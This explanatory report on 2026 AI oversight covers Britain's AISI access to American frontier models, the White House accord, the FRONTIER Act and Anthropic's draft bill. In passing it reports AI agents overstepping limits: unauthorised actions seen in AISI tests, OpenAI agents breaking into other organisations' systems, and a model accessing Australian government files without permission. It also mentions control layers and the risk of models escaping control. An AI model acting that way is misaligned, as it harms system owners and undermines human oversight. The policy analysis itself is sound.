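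For cyber risks, the claim about borders is almost literally true. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so a flaw in a common operating system endangers both. If American testers find the flaw and the maker releases a fix, Britain benefits too. But Britain can't prepare for an attack it doesn't know is possible, and the United States has no duty to share what it learns.

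A second tester may also notice something the first missed or kept quiet about. AISI, for instance, had published the unauthorised actions it recorded in its July tests of American models. If AISI has to wait until the Americans have finished, it can still provide this check, but there may be little time left to change the model before launch.

### October: access restored, on unknown terms

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. Developers could again give AISI early access to new models without getting into trouble with the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's and almost six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

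The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI's scientists were evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express reported that he did not name any others.

Narayan's naming of Argon is weak evidence that the White House had lifted any restriction, because Argon is a Google model and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. Butcher's summary of The Telegraph's report is better evidence because it covers unreleased models from all three companies, but it doesn't mention whether AISI received Mythos 5.1. When reporters asked Narayan about access in general, he said he was very confident that AISI "will be able to test" the newest models. That was a forecast, and ministers had never publicly admitted that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

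Neither government published any terms, so it is unclear whether AISI can now test at the same time as the Americans or must still wait for them to finish. The answer may not come out through Parliament either, because Narayan told a member in January that the government gives no running commentary on the models AISI tests.

Some reports made the restriction and its removal sound more formal than they were. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* described the reversal of a "ban", and Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, but Politico had reported a request. After the White House stopped objecting, AISI still had no right to the models, and each company could decide whether to share them.

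### Two permissions

AISI had always needed the developer's consent to test a model. From September it also needed the US government's, at least for the most important models. No one has pointed to any legal force behind ONCD's request, but Anthropic had already had to switch off two models in June after a letter from the Commerce Department, so it was likely to take even a polite request seriously.

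Nothing about AISI's own work had changed in the meantime. Its expert staff, good relations with the companies and much larger budget than its American counterpart's had not secured it access to Mythos 5.1, but a minister's lobbying apparently did. This shows that Britain had some influence in Washington, but also that its testers' access could depend on how well the two governments were getting on at the time. It may also make AISI more cautious about publishing embarrassing findings on American models, because it needs the White House's goodwill.

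A British law that required testing before sale would have covered Astra but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. The US government has authority over the companies themselves, wherever their customers are.

Narayan seemed to accept this. He said a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", and argued that Britain should develop more of its own. The government was putting £1.6 billion into this, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. That may produce useful companies, but American developers spend far more to stay at the frontier, so AISI will probably depend on them for years.

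### The September alarm in the United States

While the two governments argued about who should test first, pressure grew in the US to make some kind of testing compulsory. By early December, none of the federal proposals had become law.

OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework by June. Its main requirements were evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports comparable across companies, outside audits, and conditions on government purchasing. If government staff ran the evaluations, developers would be legally required to undergo the testing that CAISI did by agreement.

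The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that all four requirements relied on methods and documents that did not exist yet, so they could not all start together. Somebody first had to develop evaluations good enough to base a law on. This is a strong objection to passing all four requirements at once, but not to their aim, since a legal duty would give companies and agencies a reason to develop the methods.

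On 9 September OpenAI repeated its call in stronger terms, saying that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development required "more than voluntary commitments", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). By then some of OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

The same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday.

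On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also said existing laws gave the government enough power over technology companies.

Some senators thought those existing powers were part of the problem. In August a group of them had written to the administration about the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) argued that the government could not be passive about such capable models, but it also raised serious concerns about how the government had acted, including the lack of transparency. A law with clear procedures could in principle address both complaints.

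### The White House accord

Trump preferred an agreement. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. (In an executive order of the same day, Trump told the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed.)

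Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and tries to keep them out of other people's systems. A team inside the company checks whether this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside reviewer and makes sure the problems get fixed.

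The accord does not appoint an auditor, set a common testing method, or give CAISI or any other agency a new right to see a model before release. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Outside auditing is the most useful part of the accord, because developers otherwise do much of their own checking, but each company can choose its auditor and nobody can fine it for choosing a weak one.

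On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on some dates, which CNA (2026) listed from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls on what models do, including access to other systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
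| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The order of the dates is a little odd, because the auditor could start work a month before a company has any minimum standards to audit. The board's review, which is supposed to be the final check, is only an aim.

The dates make it easier to tell whether a company is keeping its word, although an outsider would still have to rely on the companies or the White House to find out. On 30 November, three days before the meeting, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter rules. Grande (2026) reported that both pointed to their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that had not met their safety standards. A company that pauses on its own shows that voluntary restraint can work, and it also has a commercial reason to want a law, because without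 one a less careful rival can go ahead.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Under the bill, private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would do most of the checking, and developers would not have to submit their models to a government tester.

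The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The duties increase with the size of the developer, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained such a model or started to | Publish a report on the model's abilities and risks before or at release; report critical safety incidents |
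| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years | Also publish a safety framework and follow it; have an outside audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI in three years | Also keep a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time |

The verifier has to judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

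The definition of "acceptable" is fairly loose, because the company has to reduce the risk only until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could therefore argue for accepting considerable risk. How much was allowed would depend largely on how strictly the verifiers, and the official who licenses them, judged such claims.

Under the bill, giving a model to any third party for use counts as a release, so a restricted launch would count. Anthropic would have had to publish a report on Mythos 5.1 by 1 September, though it could have redacted parts for national security. Giving a model to somebody mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so a developer could still send an unfinished model to AISI without triggering these duties.

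#### The power to stop a model

A verifier that finds a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts at most 90 days, though the secretary can renew it after a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the government has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

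These provisions would address many of the complaints about Lutnick's letter in June. The secretary would have to explain the order and list the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also make such an order the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not rule out another letter like the one in June, which rested on export law and on fears about foreign military intelligence. A government lawyer could argue that those grounds are different from imminent catastrophic risk.

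Even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, it would not have affected the models that companies were planning to release that winter. Large developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits.

#### A stricter idea in the Senate

Senate negotiators were discussing a plan closer to compulsory government testing. The Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not settled what "reasonable" meant or how much power the government should have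 to block a release, but were considering a role for the courts.

Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House members had proposed a compulsory "kill switch" and standards for controlling AI agents, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligent AI.

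### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill followed a policy framework the company had published earlier in the year, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their frontier models, publish findings and get independent evaluations. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the amount didn't depend on the result.

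Anthropic's draft has much in common with the FRONTIER Act, including the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage and the 72-hour deadline for evaluators. They differ most in who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can issue an order that the developer can only challenge afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explained that no other agency or official could halt a model's development, release or internal use.

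Anthropic had an obvious interest in this, because the Pentagon had banned the company in February and the Commerce Department had forced two of its models off the market in June. On the public evidence, the government would have struggled to convince a judge that Fable 5 was about to cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Supporters of a court's role would say the system was working as intended. But a model that really was about to cause a disaster would also stay in use until the judge ruled.

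Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information. But he considered it weaker in two important ways, giving officials almost no power to write detailed rules and making an emergency shutdown harder. He conceded that someone who took safety seriously might still limit those powers if they expected a president to use them against a company he disliked.

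The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was much harsher. He accused Anthropic of protecting its business by offering some transparency and little enforcement in exchange for overriding state laws. He thought the timing made this worse, because the Republicans were about to lose control of Congress and a later bill could be stronger.

The dispute over state laws matters because California, New York and Illinois had already passed binding laws on the safety of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both replace state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports with federal ones. If the federal rules were weaker or badly enforced, the country could end up with less oversight than before.

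### Why none of it had passed

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. At the start of December Trahan was still rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

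The midterm elections in November had improved the chances of a stricter law. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But the new members would not take their seats until January, when all unfinished bills would lapse and have to be reintroduced.

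Trump can also veto whatever the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so the Democrats would need dozens of Republicans. Enough Republicans might agree, since Thune and Cruz were both working on legislation in September, but this was untested. Federal review of frontier models before release remained voluntary.

### Burnham's global principles and British law

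Burnham wanted to settle the question internationally. At the United Nations in September, he called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, with Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries. He planned to make this the main subject of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies. He also presented the proposal as good for business, saying he was looking for a "sweet spot" between developing AI and keeping it safe.

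Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". His opposition is a serious obstacle because the G20 works by consensus and the leading developers are mostly American. It is also hard for Britain to act as a broker when one party can cut off its testers. Other governments might still welcome common standards, especially those that have had trouble with AI agents. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that same week that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission.

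By early December, Burnham's government had announced no plan to give AISI legal powers. In April, three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Narayan was asked about compulsory independent assessments and repeated that Britain preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use. By October he was preparing to warn that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, but the accompanying measures were mostly about defence against attacks. He planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give companies running critical infrastructure stricter duties to report AI-related security breaches. The government would learn more about attacks after they happened, but the amendment would not require developers to show AISI anything.

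The Labour MP Alex Sobel went much further with a private member's bill to ban anyone in Britain from building superintelligent AI. Under the bill, ministers would also have to watch for systems that might lead to it and limit them. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support.
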